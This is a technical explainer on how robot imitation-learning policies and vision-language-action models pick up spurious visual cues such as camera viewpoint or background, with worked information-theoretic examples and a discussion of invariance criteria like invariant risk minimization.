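# Spurious correlations in robot perception and the learning of features that stay stable across environments

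## How a robot turns camera images into actions, and what a spurious cue is

A robot that works from cameras must turn pixel values into a motion, such as closing a gripper around a cup or steering a car to the left. Engineers rarely write the rules for this by hand any more. Instead, they train a neural network on examples, and the network learns whatever regularities in them help it reproduce the right action. Some of these regularities concern the object the robot should handle, but others concern the table under it, the position of the camera or the light in the room, and these hold only in places like those where the examples were recorded. A spurious cue is something visible, such as a tablecloth, that accompanied the right action in the recordings but has no bearing on what the right action is.

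### Two designs

In the older design, a perception module turns the image into a description of the scene, and a planner computes a motion from that description. The module usually includes a detector, which draws a box around each object and names it; a segmenter, which assigns every pixel to an object or to the background; and a localiser, which estimates where the robot is. To fetch a cup, the planner needs a box labelled "cup", a distance and a free path, and it receives no information about how the tablecloth looks. A spurious visual cue can therefore do harm only by causing a wrong name, a missing box or a wrong position in the perception module's output, and an engineer can inspect each of these.

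The newer design drops the intermediate description. A single learned function, the policy, maps the robot's observations and any instruction directly to its next actions. Engineers mostly train the policy by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the commands sent to the arm. Each recording is called a demonstration. The demonstrations don't indicate which part of each image the person was responding to. Training adjusts the policy's parameters until it outputs roughly the recorded commands when given the recorded images. The robot can then run without the person. The policy takes a camera image and outputs a short series of movements, the arm carries them out, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

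These policies vary considerably in size and inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used Diffusion Policy, which has no language input and works from the two latest observations, with images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It also used π0 ("pi-zero"), a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model, and it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. In π0, the image-and-text part has about two billion parameters, and a network of 300 million parameters produces the movements, fifty steps at a time. The written instruction lets one VLA do many tasks, but it is only one of the inputs, and imitation learning by itself does not guarantee that it affects the output.

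### The spoon and the Coke can

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded independently, using different arms and cameras in different rooms. Researchers use it to train generalist policies, which are single networks meant to handle many tasks in many places. One part of the collection, Bridge, includes the task of putting a spoon on a towel. The task of picking up a Coke can occurs only in another part, RT-1, which comes from a different robot.

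Both robots also exist in simulation. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real recordings. They placed photographs of the real backgrounds behind the simulated objects and tuned the simulated arm until logged commands moved it along the logged paths, without aiming for exact replicas. Over roughly 1,500 test episodes, success in the simulator correlated strongly with success on the real robots, and the simulated runs reproduced how sensitive a policy was to changes in the scene. A failure in SIMPLER is therefore some evidence about the physical robot, though Li and colleagues call any simulator an imperfect proxy.

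In this simulator, Xing and colleagues gave three generalist policies the instruction "put the spoon on the towel". All three consistently performed the task of picking up the Coke can instead.

The spoon task was in the training collection, so missing data cannot be the reason. The arms carried out a coherent task from a different part of the collection, as one would expect if the look of the scene, and not the sentence, selected the task. Xing and colleagues also explain it this way, saying that the parts of the collection look so different from one another that an image is enough to identify which part it resembles, and this narrows down the task.

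The case is limited as evidence because Xing and colleagues present it as an illustration, without a count of trials. They also acknowledge that they have not identified which correlations a policy exploits when it is trained on such a large and mixed collection. The policy could be relying on the table, the camera angle, the arm in the picture or several of these. A further experiment in the same paper is evidence against another explanation, that simulated pictures looked strange to policies trained on real ones. The group fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful runs recorded inside SIMPLER, 116 from the RT-1 scenes and 126 from the Bridge scenes, so that the simulated look was familiar. π0 still failed completely to follow the instruction outside the combinations in its training data.

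The researchers planted the cue themselves in an experiment on a physical arm, so there was no doubt what it was. They recorded twenty demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all through the left camera, and twenty of doing the same with a snack bag, all through the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. After fine-tuning on these recordings, π0 tended to reach for the bag that had been paired with the camera in use, whichever bag the instruction named.

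### The terms, applied to the case

An image of a scene depends on many factors, such as the background, the kind of object, its position and the type of arm, and the instruction is another factor. A *task-relevant factor* is a property of the scene or the instruction that determines the correct action. In the spoon example, these are the instruction and the positions of the spoon and the towel. A *nuisance factor* is a property that can change without changing what the robot should achieve, such as the texture of the table. Camera angle is also a nuisance factor. Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel, and the policy has to compute the movement differently, but the spoon still belongs on the towel. Xing and colleagues call a nuisance factor a "task-irrelevant factor". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the wider field, uses the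 term "spurious attribute".

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical association between a nuisance factor and the correct action that holds in the training data but not in general. In Open X-Embodiment, the Coke task appears only with the look of the RT-1 recordings, so that look makes the Coke task more likely. The association need not be perfect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a physical task in which a robot pulls a book off a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book is stacked above it. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour, so the colour helped predict the motion without determining it. Under Ye and colleagues' definition, the same attribute occurs with more than one correct answer, so a model that relies on the attribute must get some cases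 wrong.

A *shortcut* is a policy's use of a spurious correlation to choose its actions. Counting how often a cue and an action occur together in the recordings can reveal the correlation, but not whether the trained policy uses it. To find that out, someone has to change the scene and watch what the robot does.

An *environment* is one setting in which people collect data or test a robot, with its own room, lighting, cameras and objects. The RT-1 and Bridge recordings come from different environments. Test conditions are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when the training data did not contain them, including when they combine familiar factors in a new way. In the two-bag example, both cameras, both bags and both sentences had appeared in training, and only the pairing of camera and sentence was new. Someone who checked the objects, rooms and commands separately would have missed this.

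A designer wants the network to rely on a *stable feature* instead of the shortcut, meaning a learned quantity whose relation to the correct action stays the same across environments. A feature is something the network computes from its input, unlike a factor, which is a property of the world. The spoon's position relative to the gripper is a good candidate because it determines the right movement on any table. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the requirement for a picking task: once the object's shape and pose are fixed, the background texture should not change the probability of any action.

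### Origin in image classification

The idea comes from work on programs that name what is in a photograph. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network to identify animals in pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place, so the background hardly changes. The network got 19.06% of new pictures wrong at sites that were in the training data and 41.04% wrong at other sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new sites, which suggests that the scenery around the animal was not the only cause. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such findings under the name "shortcut learning" and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.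 In their simplest demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this layout but no better than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues credit earlier work on "dataset bias" and cite the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' posture. In July 2026, *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) described shortcut learning as a problem that had only recently begun to receive attention in robotics.

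### Why a fluent error is a safety matter

The policies in the spoon case failed by carrying out a practised task on the wrong object. This is harder to notice than other failures that may occur in an unfamiliar scene, such as the arm stopping, wavering, or closing its gripper on air. An operator who watches only the motion has no reason to step in, and an automatic monitor that looks for stalls, collisions or jerky movement would not detect the failure. Detecting it requires comparing the motion with the instruction. The mistake is harmless with a drink can, but it would be serious if the robot fetched the wrong medicine from the spot where the right bottle usually stands.

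Scores from Xing and colleagues give only a partial picture of how often shortcuts produce this kind of smooth error. Human evaluators watched a video of each trial and gave it 1 if the robot plainly pursued the wrong task, 0.5 if it hesitated or reached for a point between the two objects, and 0 if it attempted what the instruction asked for. In the SIMPLER experiment with fine-tuned π0, the average was 1.0, which leaves hardly any room for hesitant trials. In two experiments on the physical arm, the averages were 0.6 and 0.8, so some of those trials must have been hesitant or correct. The smooth error is therefore common but not universal. The scores rate visible movement and don't measure the policy's internal certainty.

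Image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. Beery and colleagues show a bobcat at a new site that their network labelled a cat in three successive pictures, with an average confidence of 0.82, and another bobcat that it labelled a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty. Detectors did better in the camera-trap study. Their precision, on a standard measure, fell only from about 77% at familiar sites to 70 or 71% at new ones, and in the missed animals that Beery and colleagues show, the best detection had a confidence below 0.2. These are a few selected examples, and they involve animals, so they can't be used to estimate how often a robot's errors would come with high or low confidence. They do suggest that a robot with a separate perception module will sometimes get a low confidence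 score, and could respond by slowing down or asking for help. A policy that outputs only movements provides no such score unless its designers add one.

Good results in familiar places also don't show that a policy relies on the right cues. Policies still rely on camera viewpoint, background and lighting, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026). *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) questions whether a successful VLA has learned to combine instruction and scene at all. It may instead blend stored movements triggered by the scene's appearance. If every test kitchen resembles the kitchen in the training data and poses the same task, a policy that relies on the tablecloth can score as well as one that relies on the instruction.

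## How background cues get into the data and then into the policy

A tablecloth can mislead a policy only if it appeared more often with some actions than with others in the training recordings. This happens routinely in large robot datasets, because each laboratory keeps its own table and cameras fixed and records a few tasks many times each.

### A collection in pieces

Xing and colleagues measured how far this goes in Open X-Embodiment. They took 27 of its sub-datasets, a selection that several generalist policies had used for training, and passed the first camera image of every episode through two pretrained image networks. These turn a picture into a long list of numbers, a vector, and similar pictures get similar vectors. Another network did the same for the written instructions. The group scaled all vectors to length one and defined the diversity of a sub-dataset $D$ as

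$$\text{diversity}(D)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim D}\left[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\right]}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of two examples drawn at random from $D$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws, and $t$ sets how close two examples must be to count as similar. Diversity is 1 if all the pictures are identical and grows as their vectors spread apart. For disparity, the group drew $a$ and $b$ from two different sub-datasets, averaged the similarity over all pairs of sub-datasets, and again took the inverse.

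Every sub-dataset scored far below common photograph datasets such as ImageNet and COCO, for both images and text. Even DROID, a more recent robot dataset designed to be more diverse, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The size of that gap is partly due to the exponential in the formula, so the ranking is more informative than the ratio between scores. With $t=20$, the value used for this comparison, a set whose images all lie at a squared distance of 0.1 from one another scores about 7, while one with squared distances of 0.5 scores about 22,000.

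The disparity results depend on $t$, which sets how closely images must resemble each other to count as similar. The robot sub-datasets are further apart than the photograph collections when only near-duplicates count, but closer together when looser resemblance counts. This makes sense because most of the robot images show an arm over an indoor table, but hardly any two laboratories have the same table.

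The sub-datasets also share few tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks in the collection, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.70% of sub-dataset pairs share any task. The count seems to be of distinct sentences, so it would miss shared tasks that are worded differently, but most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks anyway.

Some individual sub-datasets also split into visible clusters. In one from Carnegie Mellon University, the scene and the task change together. In one from Berkeley, people moving around the laboratory changed the background during recording, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In a third, Language Table, the clusters arose only because the lighting changed occasionally, independently of the task. Xing and colleagues consider this harmless. The harm depends on whether the scene varies with the task, which a measure of visual diversity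 alone cannot detect. The researchers also could not measure the diversity of task-relevant factors such as object positions, because nobody has labelled them at this scale.

### How much the scene reveals about the task

Information theory offers a way to express how closely two factors are tied. Let $u$ be a task-relevant factor, such as which object the robot should fetch, and $v$ a nuisance factor, such as the camera viewpoint. The entropy $H(u)$ is the uncertainty about $u$ in bits: 1 bit for two equally likely objects, 2 bits for four. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the viewpoint reduces the uncertainty about the object. Xing and colleagues use a normalised version,

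$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

which is 0 when the two factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

They then consider a collection made of two sub-datasets that have no objects and no viewpoints in common. They assume that both contribute equally to the mixture and that, within each one, object and viewpoint are independent. Under these assumptions the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an example came from. That is worth exactly 1 bit, since the two are equally likely, and the viewpoint reveals nothing further about the object. So $I(u,v)=1$. The uncertainty about the object is the average of the uncertainties inside the two sub-datasets plus the 1 bit for not knowing which sub-dataset it is, and the same holds for the viewpoint. Putting these into the definition gives

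$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the four entropies inside the sub-datasets, two for the objects and two for the viewpoints.

If each sub-dataset has one object and one viewpoint, all four entropies are zero, so $C=0$ and the result is 1. This was the case in the two-bag experiment, where the left camera view always appeared with the tissue bag. If each sub-dataset has four equally likely objects and four equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the result falls to 1/3.

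The viewpoint remains just as reliable a cue when diversity increases. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, and only its share of the total has fallen. With four objects per sub-dataset, the viewpoint still cuts the candidates from eight to four without error. But the policy now has to get the remaining 2 bits from somewhere else, such as the instruction, so it cannot reproduce the demonstrations from the viewpoint alone.

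The same reasoning applies to more than two sub-datasets. With 27 sub-datasets of equal size and nothing in common, knowing the sub-dataset gives about 4.75 bits of information. If each contains four objects and four viewpoints, the normalised value is about 0.70. Pooling more isolated recordings therefore strengthens the link between objects and viewpoints. Xing and colleagues likewise warn that adding more data of the same fragmented kind can harm generalisation.

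Sharing objects or viewpoints between the sub-datasets should loosen the tie, and a second proposition addresses this. Let $S$ be the total probability, added up over both sub-datasets and both factors, of the values that the sub-datasets have in common. It runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared), and the proposition gives an upper bound:

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+(4-S)}.$$

When the sub-datasets share every value, the bound is zero. But the proof works only if each shared value is equally frequent in both sub-datasets, a condition the proposition does not state. Suppose both contain the same two objects and the same two viewpoints, but object 1 and viewpoint 1 each appear in 99% of the first sub-dataset's examples and only 1% of the second's. The bound on the correlation is still zero, but the actual value is about 0.86. The book-pulling task in the previous section had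 a milder form of this skew, since both motions occurred with both backgrounds but in unequal proportions. A few demonstrations of the rarer combinations do little to reduce the correlation.

Xing and colleagues assume that factors are independent within each sub-dataset, which they call approximately valid because laboratories record under controlled conditions. Their own examples from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley violate this assumption, and in such cases the formula understates how much can be inferred from the scene.

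### Why training favours the scene over the sentence

Mutual information can show that a cue is available to a policy, but not that the policy will use it. When both the viewpoint and the instruction predict the action in training, a policy could rely on either and reach the same training error, so something else must determine which one it uses.

Policies may learn background cues because neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency machine-learning researchers had described by 2019. The colour of a table is simpler to extract from the input than the meaning of a sentence and the position of the object it refers to. Xing and colleagues also argue that training favours whichever factor varies more. In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets differ more from one another in their images than in their instructions, because laboratories use similar wording ("pick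 up", "open", "put into") in rooms that look different.

The argument uses a linear model whose output is $\omega_1u+\omega_2v$ plus a constant. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and changes each one at a rate proportional to the covariance between its factor and the correct action. Moving the sub-datasets ten times further apart in $v$ makes that covariance roughly ten times larger, so the weight on $v$ grows about ten times as fast.

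A policy can rely more on the viewpoint than on the instruction only because the viewpoint is coded with larger numbers. Suppose the correct action is +1 in one sub-dataset and −1 in the other, the instruction is coded as +1 and −1, and the viewpoint as +10 and −10. Both predict the action equally well in training, but training ends with a weight of 1/101 on the instruction and 10/101 on the viewpoint. The output is then exactly right for every training example. If the instruction from the first sub-dataset is combined with the viewpoint from the second, however, the output is (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, when the correct action is +1.

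A deep network is not a linear model, and the comparison of distances is loose, since the image and text vectors come from different networks and neither is the policy's own representation. The group presents the link to the spoon case as a hypothesis. Newer evidence indicates, though, that the scale of an input affects what a robot policy learns. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies in a simulator on an endless stream of fresh scripted demonstrations. The policies received exact positions and joint angles instead of images. Some received the spatial coordinates multiplied by 10 or by 0.1, which doesn't change the information they contain. Training and validation errors were almost identical across the versions, but success at the task differed substantially. The versions also differed in how closely their actions matched the script's in the states that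 the policies themselves reached. The experiment shows that two policies can have nearly the same error on recorded data and still behave differently when they control the robot, and that more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily remove the difference. It doesn't demonstrate a shortcut, because it contained no planted nuisance factor.

### Cues that come from the robot's own actions

Unlike a program that labels photographs, a robot changes what it sees next, so traces of its past actions appear in its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the consequence with two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives the full camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The first network learns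 to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well because the light is on for almost all the time the driver is braking. When the network drives the car itself, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so the car continues towards a pedestrian. The network trained with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it receives less information.

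This failure is now generally known as causal confusion. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe it as a policy attending to features that correlate with the expert's actions but don't cause them, so the policy has low error on recordings but behaves poorly in control. They distinguish it from cases where the expert reacts to something the robot cannot perceive, such as a car horn when the robot has only cameras. Covering the brake light fixes only the first problem, because a robot with only cameras still can't hear the horn.

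Unlike the cues that laboratories introduce, causal confusion makes a policy fail even when its surroundings stay the same. A policy that relies on the brake light fails as soon as it takes over the controls, even in the car and street where the recordings were made, whereas one that relies on the tablecloth works until someone changes the tablecloth. Testing on held-out recordings misses both problems, but a test drive on the same street exposes the reliance on the brake light.

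De Haan and colleagues tested versions of the brake-light thought experiment in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies trained with and without this addition all reached near-zero error on held-out expert data, but those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they scored lower than the others despite having lower validation error.

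"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reprints results from an earlier study by other researchers, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's recent path predicted the human's actions better than the one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though its collision count varied widely.

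A record of past positions is harmful here because it reveals what the driver was just doing. People move smoothly, and with many commands per second, each is nearly a copy of the one before. A policy that repeats its last command will almost always match the recordings. It will be wrong at the few moments when the action has to change, such as when a driver begins to brake or a gripper should close, but these add little to the average error. Such a policy would keep a car stopped at a red light even after the light turned green.

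### Does history still mislead newer policies?

Much has changed since those experiments. Their systems are small by present standards, and policies now often predict a series of actions at once. Most designers avoided the problem by giving their policies only the latest one or two frames. But some tasks need memory. A robot that has to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl cannot tell from the current image alone how many it has already put in. Several groups returned to the problem in 2026.

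Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested four such tasks on a physical two-armed robot. Policies that saw only the current image succeeded in 14.4% of trials on average. Policies that also saw evenly spaced past frames averaged 12.8%, doing better on two tasks and worse on the other two. In the marshmallow task, a policy with history sometimes replayed the sequence of a demonstration regardless of what the cameras showed. It would go through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, or try to grasp again when it already held some.

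The group attributes this to the demonstrations' limited coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a narrow selection of them. A robot that fumbles a grasp soon has a history that no demonstration contains. In a simulated task in which the robot types a password, the researchers tested whether they could read the number of buttons pressed so far from a policy's internal features. They could do so on expert recordings. On the policy's own runs, the error of this readout was 7.2 times as high as on the recordings when the policy had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high when it had learned to predict 50. Longer predictions evidently help, perhaps because the last command is a poor guide to what the arm should be doing a second later, but they don't solve the problem.

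To make the network learn the right feature, the researchers trained the image encoder explicitly to report the true number of pressed buttons. The encoder's count became more accurate on expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the task success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had evidently learned a way to count that worked only in histories like the expert's. Training a network on labels for the correct quantity therefore does not guarantee that it will compute that quantity from the correct evidence.

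More data helped in one study but did not always help in another. Given enough demonstrations of a mug-swapping task, the policy with evenly spaced history caught up with the group's own method. That method keeps only a few key moments, such as a drawer coming open, and averaged 53.6% on the four physical tasks. In Park and Levine's simulator, policies that received the last 24 states matched the demonstrations better than policies without history but could still perform worse, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. Park and Levine leave open whether the policies copied past actions or had a larger range of inputs on which to make mistakes. The two findings are compatible because an unlimited supply of near-expert demonstrations can still contain few of the histories that a policy's own mistakes produce.

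Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, reduced the problem to a point that moves along a line to one of two goals. The correct goal is shown only once, on the way. Success rates fell as the task required longer memory, and adding demonstrations seemed to help less and less. On their robot tasks, a policy given every past frame never succeeded, although such a large input could make training fail for reasons other than a spurious cue.

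*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that history does not always hurt a policy. It points out that human demonstrators act on memory. A person may pause before inserting a part, and a policy with two frames of input cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so it hovers indefinitely. In a simulated furniture task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, policies with 12 to 20 frames of history reached 93.2%, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The margin is small, but increasing the history from two to eight frames also improved results in two delicate physical tasks, including shaking a single pill out of a bottle. For the furniture task, the researchers gave the policy a separate image encoder for older frames and randomly blanked the features of recent frames during training. With only 200 demonstrations,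 the long-history policies still underperformed when they replanned at nearly every step.

Across these results, the risk of causal confusion grows with the amount of input and shrinks as the training data covers more situations, so memory does not always hurt a policy. The results also agree with the older work that lower error on recorded data is not evidence that the extra input helped.

### Breaking the pairing on purpose

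Finding out which cue a policy follows requires separating cues that appeared together in training. A *swap test* does this by reversing the training pairing between a nuisance factor and a task. If task A always came with viewpoint A and task B with viewpoint B, the tester commands task B from viewpoint A and task A from viewpoint B. Everything in the scene is familiar, so a policy that does task A from viewpoint A when commanded to do task B is following the viewpoint.

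The *shortcut degree* is the share of swap-test trials in which the policy does the task that the nuisance factor was paired with instead of the commanded one. Xing and colleagues compute it by averaging their evaluators' marks, with an ambiguous trial counting as half. A score of 0.6 over ten trials could therefore mean six clear shortcuts and four correct attempts, or three clear shortcuts, six ambiguous trials and one correct attempt. A robot can score 0 and still drop the object, so the group reports the success rate separately.

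They used this test to check their theory in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. In all ten tasks in the part they chose, the robot must put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ only in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names that place. The original scenes contain two bowls, but the researchers removed one so that a policy without language could also do the task. The image alone then shows where to reach, so a policy that fails the swap test is ignoring the visible bowl as well as the instruction.

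The researchers built each training set from two halves that used different bowl positions and different ranges of camera angles. For each task, they rendered 50 recorded movements from four random angles each, giving 200 demonstrations. They then varied the width of each range of angles (viewpoint diversity), the distance between the centres of the ranges (viewpoint disparity), the number of bowl positions in each half (one to five), and whether the positions of the two halves were spatially separate or intermingled.

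The group trained Diffusion Policy and MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, from scratch. It fine-tuned a third model, π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets, to see whether such pretraining protects a policy from spurious correlations.

At the unfavourable settings, all three models relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the swapped conditions. Wider ranges of angles and smaller distances between those ranges lowered the shortcut degree and raised success rates above zero. More bowl positions and intermingled layouts also helped, except that more positions did not help Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without an instruction, it had trouble identifying the relevant part of the image.

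As conditions improved, the shortcut faded before the policies began to succeed. A success rate of zero would therefore look the same for a policy that still follows the viewpoint and for one that has stopped following it but cannot yet do the task.

These experiments show the direction of the effects more reliably than their size. The researchers searched for the range of settings in which behaviour changes from robust to shortcut-driven, so the curves show where a policy is sensitive, not how it would perform with a typical dataset. The settings also differ between models, so the results can't be used to rank them. The diversity experiment widened two ranges around fixed centres, which also narrowed the gap between them, so it did not vary diversity alone.

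In the most instructive result, adding viewpoints made performance worse. The group increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success in the swapped conditions dropped to zero, on the same test positions and viewpoints as before. The theory explains the drop by how closely viewpoint and task were linked. If each of the two original viewpoints covered five tasks, knowing the viewpoint still left five candidates, and the normalised mutual information was about 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, the viewpoint identifies the task and the value is 1. The change also broke the assumption of independence within each half of the data and turned two sub-datasets into ten. The number of viewpoints is therefore a poor measure of a dataset, and the number of different tasks recorded from each viewpoint is a better one. On a physical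 arm, the group weakened a similar correlation by recording just one additional object through both cameras.

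## What a feature must satisfy to count as stable

Researchers call a feature "invariant" when something about it stays the same across environments, but they differ on what must stay the same. It may be how often each value of the feature occurs, how the feature relates to the correct action, or what the policy does when someone edits a nuisance factor. A feature can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

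An invented example illustrates the differences. A robot reaches for a cup that is equally often on its left and on its right. Other objects often hide part of the cup, so the robot's estimate of the cup's position indicates the correct side 80% of the time in every environment. The tablecloth is blue when the cup is on the left and white when it is on the right in 90% of the demonstrations in kitchen A and 85% of those in kitchen B. In the other demonstrations, the colours are reversed. In the kitchen where the robot will work, the original rule holds only 10% of the time. For a given correct side, errors in the position estimate are independent of the tablecloth's colour.

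### The same distribution everywhere

Let $X$ be what the robot observes, $Y$ the correct action and $\Phi(X)$ a feature that the network computes from $X$. The simplest requirement is that the feature's values occur equally often in every environment:

$$P_e(\Phi(X))=P_{e'}(\Phi(X))\quad\text{for all environments } e,e'.$$

This condition is practical because an engineer can check it with images alone, without knowing the correct actions in a new place. Many methods for adapting a network to a new place train the network to meet it.

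A feature that is always zero meets the first requirement but can't help a robot find a cup. The feature must therefore also be sufficient, which here means that it carries enough information to choose actions that achieve the success rate the task requires in every environment. The statistical definition, under which a feature is sufficient if nothing else in the observation would improve the prediction, is too strict here. Position would fail it in kitchens A and B, because the colour of the tablecloth improves the prediction there.

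Colour also meets the distribution requirement. In each of the three kitchens, half the pictures show a blue cloth, and only the pairing between colour and the correct side changes from kitchen to kitchen. Matching distributions would therefore not remove this shortcut.

It can even exclude the right feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a problem with two possible answers. Each is correct half the time in the first environment, but one of them is correct 90% of the time in the second. A network whose features have the same distribution in both must give each answer equally often in both. If it gives each answer half the time, it can be right in at most 60% of cases in the second environment, although ordinary training on the first would have carried over without trouble. (The paper puts the ceiling at 20%, but such a network could give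 the common answer correctly in 50% of cases and the rare one in 10%.)

A refinement compares the distributions separately for each correct action. Colour then fails, as it should, because blue appears in 90% of the left-hand demonstrations in kitchen A and 85% in kitchen B. But the cup's exact position would also fail if the left-hand cups stood near the table's edge in one kitchen and near its middle in the other, even though the same rule for reaching works in both.

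### The same relation to the correct action

The second definition lets the feature's values vary in frequency and asks only that a given value always implies the same thing about the correct action. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, derive this from an idea about causes. Suppose a dataset records several named variables, and $S$ is the set of those that directly cause the outcome $Y$. Then in every environment $e$

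$$Y^e=g(X^e_S,\varepsilon^e),$$

where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same everywhere and the noise is independent of $X^e_S$. Everything else about the variables may change. This amounts to saying that $P_e(Y\mid X_S)$ is the same in all environments.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, reverses this. It tests whether each subset of the variables has a relation to the outcome that differs between environments, and keeps the subsets for which the test finds no difference. It then reports only the variables that all the remaining subsets share, which makes it cautious. In the invented example, the subset containing only position passes the test, but so does the empty subset, because left and right are equally common in both kitchens. These two subsets have no variable in common, so the method reports nothing, which avoids a false claim about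 colour but also fails to identify position.

The guarantee also assumes that the environments do not change how the outcome follows from its causes. This assumption fails if demonstrators in one laboratory grasp mugs by the handle and those in another grasp them by the rim. The mug's pose then has a different relation to the recorded action in each laboratory, so a test for stability would reject pose, the feature the designer wants. Recording the grasp style or making it part of the instruction would fix this.

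Images pose a further difficulty because their variables are pixels, and no pixel by itself causes the correct action. The number of subsets also doubles with each variable and passes a million at twenty. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, therefore learns the feature instead of choosing it from a list. A network $\Phi$ computes the feature, and a second function $w$ turns it into a prediction. With $R^e$ as the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

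$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The first part minimizes the total error. The condition after "subject to" requires the same $w$ to be the best way to use the feature in each environment separately. If the best $w$ for kitchen A relies on the feature more than the best $w$ for kitchen B, no single $w$ can be best in both, and the condition excludes the feature. For common error measures, the condition holds exactly when, for each value of the feature, the average correct action is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

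Actions can differ between environments in ways that matter to a robot even when their average is the same. If demonstrators in one kitchen pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and those in another lift the arm straight over it, the average sideways movement is zero in both. A policy that models the whole range of possible actions therefore needs a stricter condition, that the full distribution $P_e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ stay the same across environments. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), several successors of IRM aim for this.

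### The kitchens worked out

With equal numbers of demonstrations from kitchens A and B, colour indicates the correct side in 87.5% of the pooled data and position in 80%. Colour is right and position wrong in 0.875 × 0.2 = 17.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%. Colour is therefore right in 64% of disagreements, so a predictor trained on the pooled data with both features uses colour whenever they disagree.

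| The predictor uses | Correct in kitchen A | Correct in kitchen B | Same relation in both? | Correct in the new kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% | yes | 50% |
| position | 80% | 80% | yes | 80% |
| colour | 90% | 85% | no | 10% |
| both | 90% | 85% | no | 10% |

Colour and position together are not stable either, because their relation to the correct side also changes between kitchens. When the two disagree, colour is right 69% of the time in kitchen A and 59% in kitchen B. Only the empty feature and position alone meet the condition, and position has the smaller error, so the IRM objective selects it. Using position alone lowers accuracy in the familiar kitchens by 7.5 percentage points, so a benchmark that tests only in those kitchens would rank the better policy lower.

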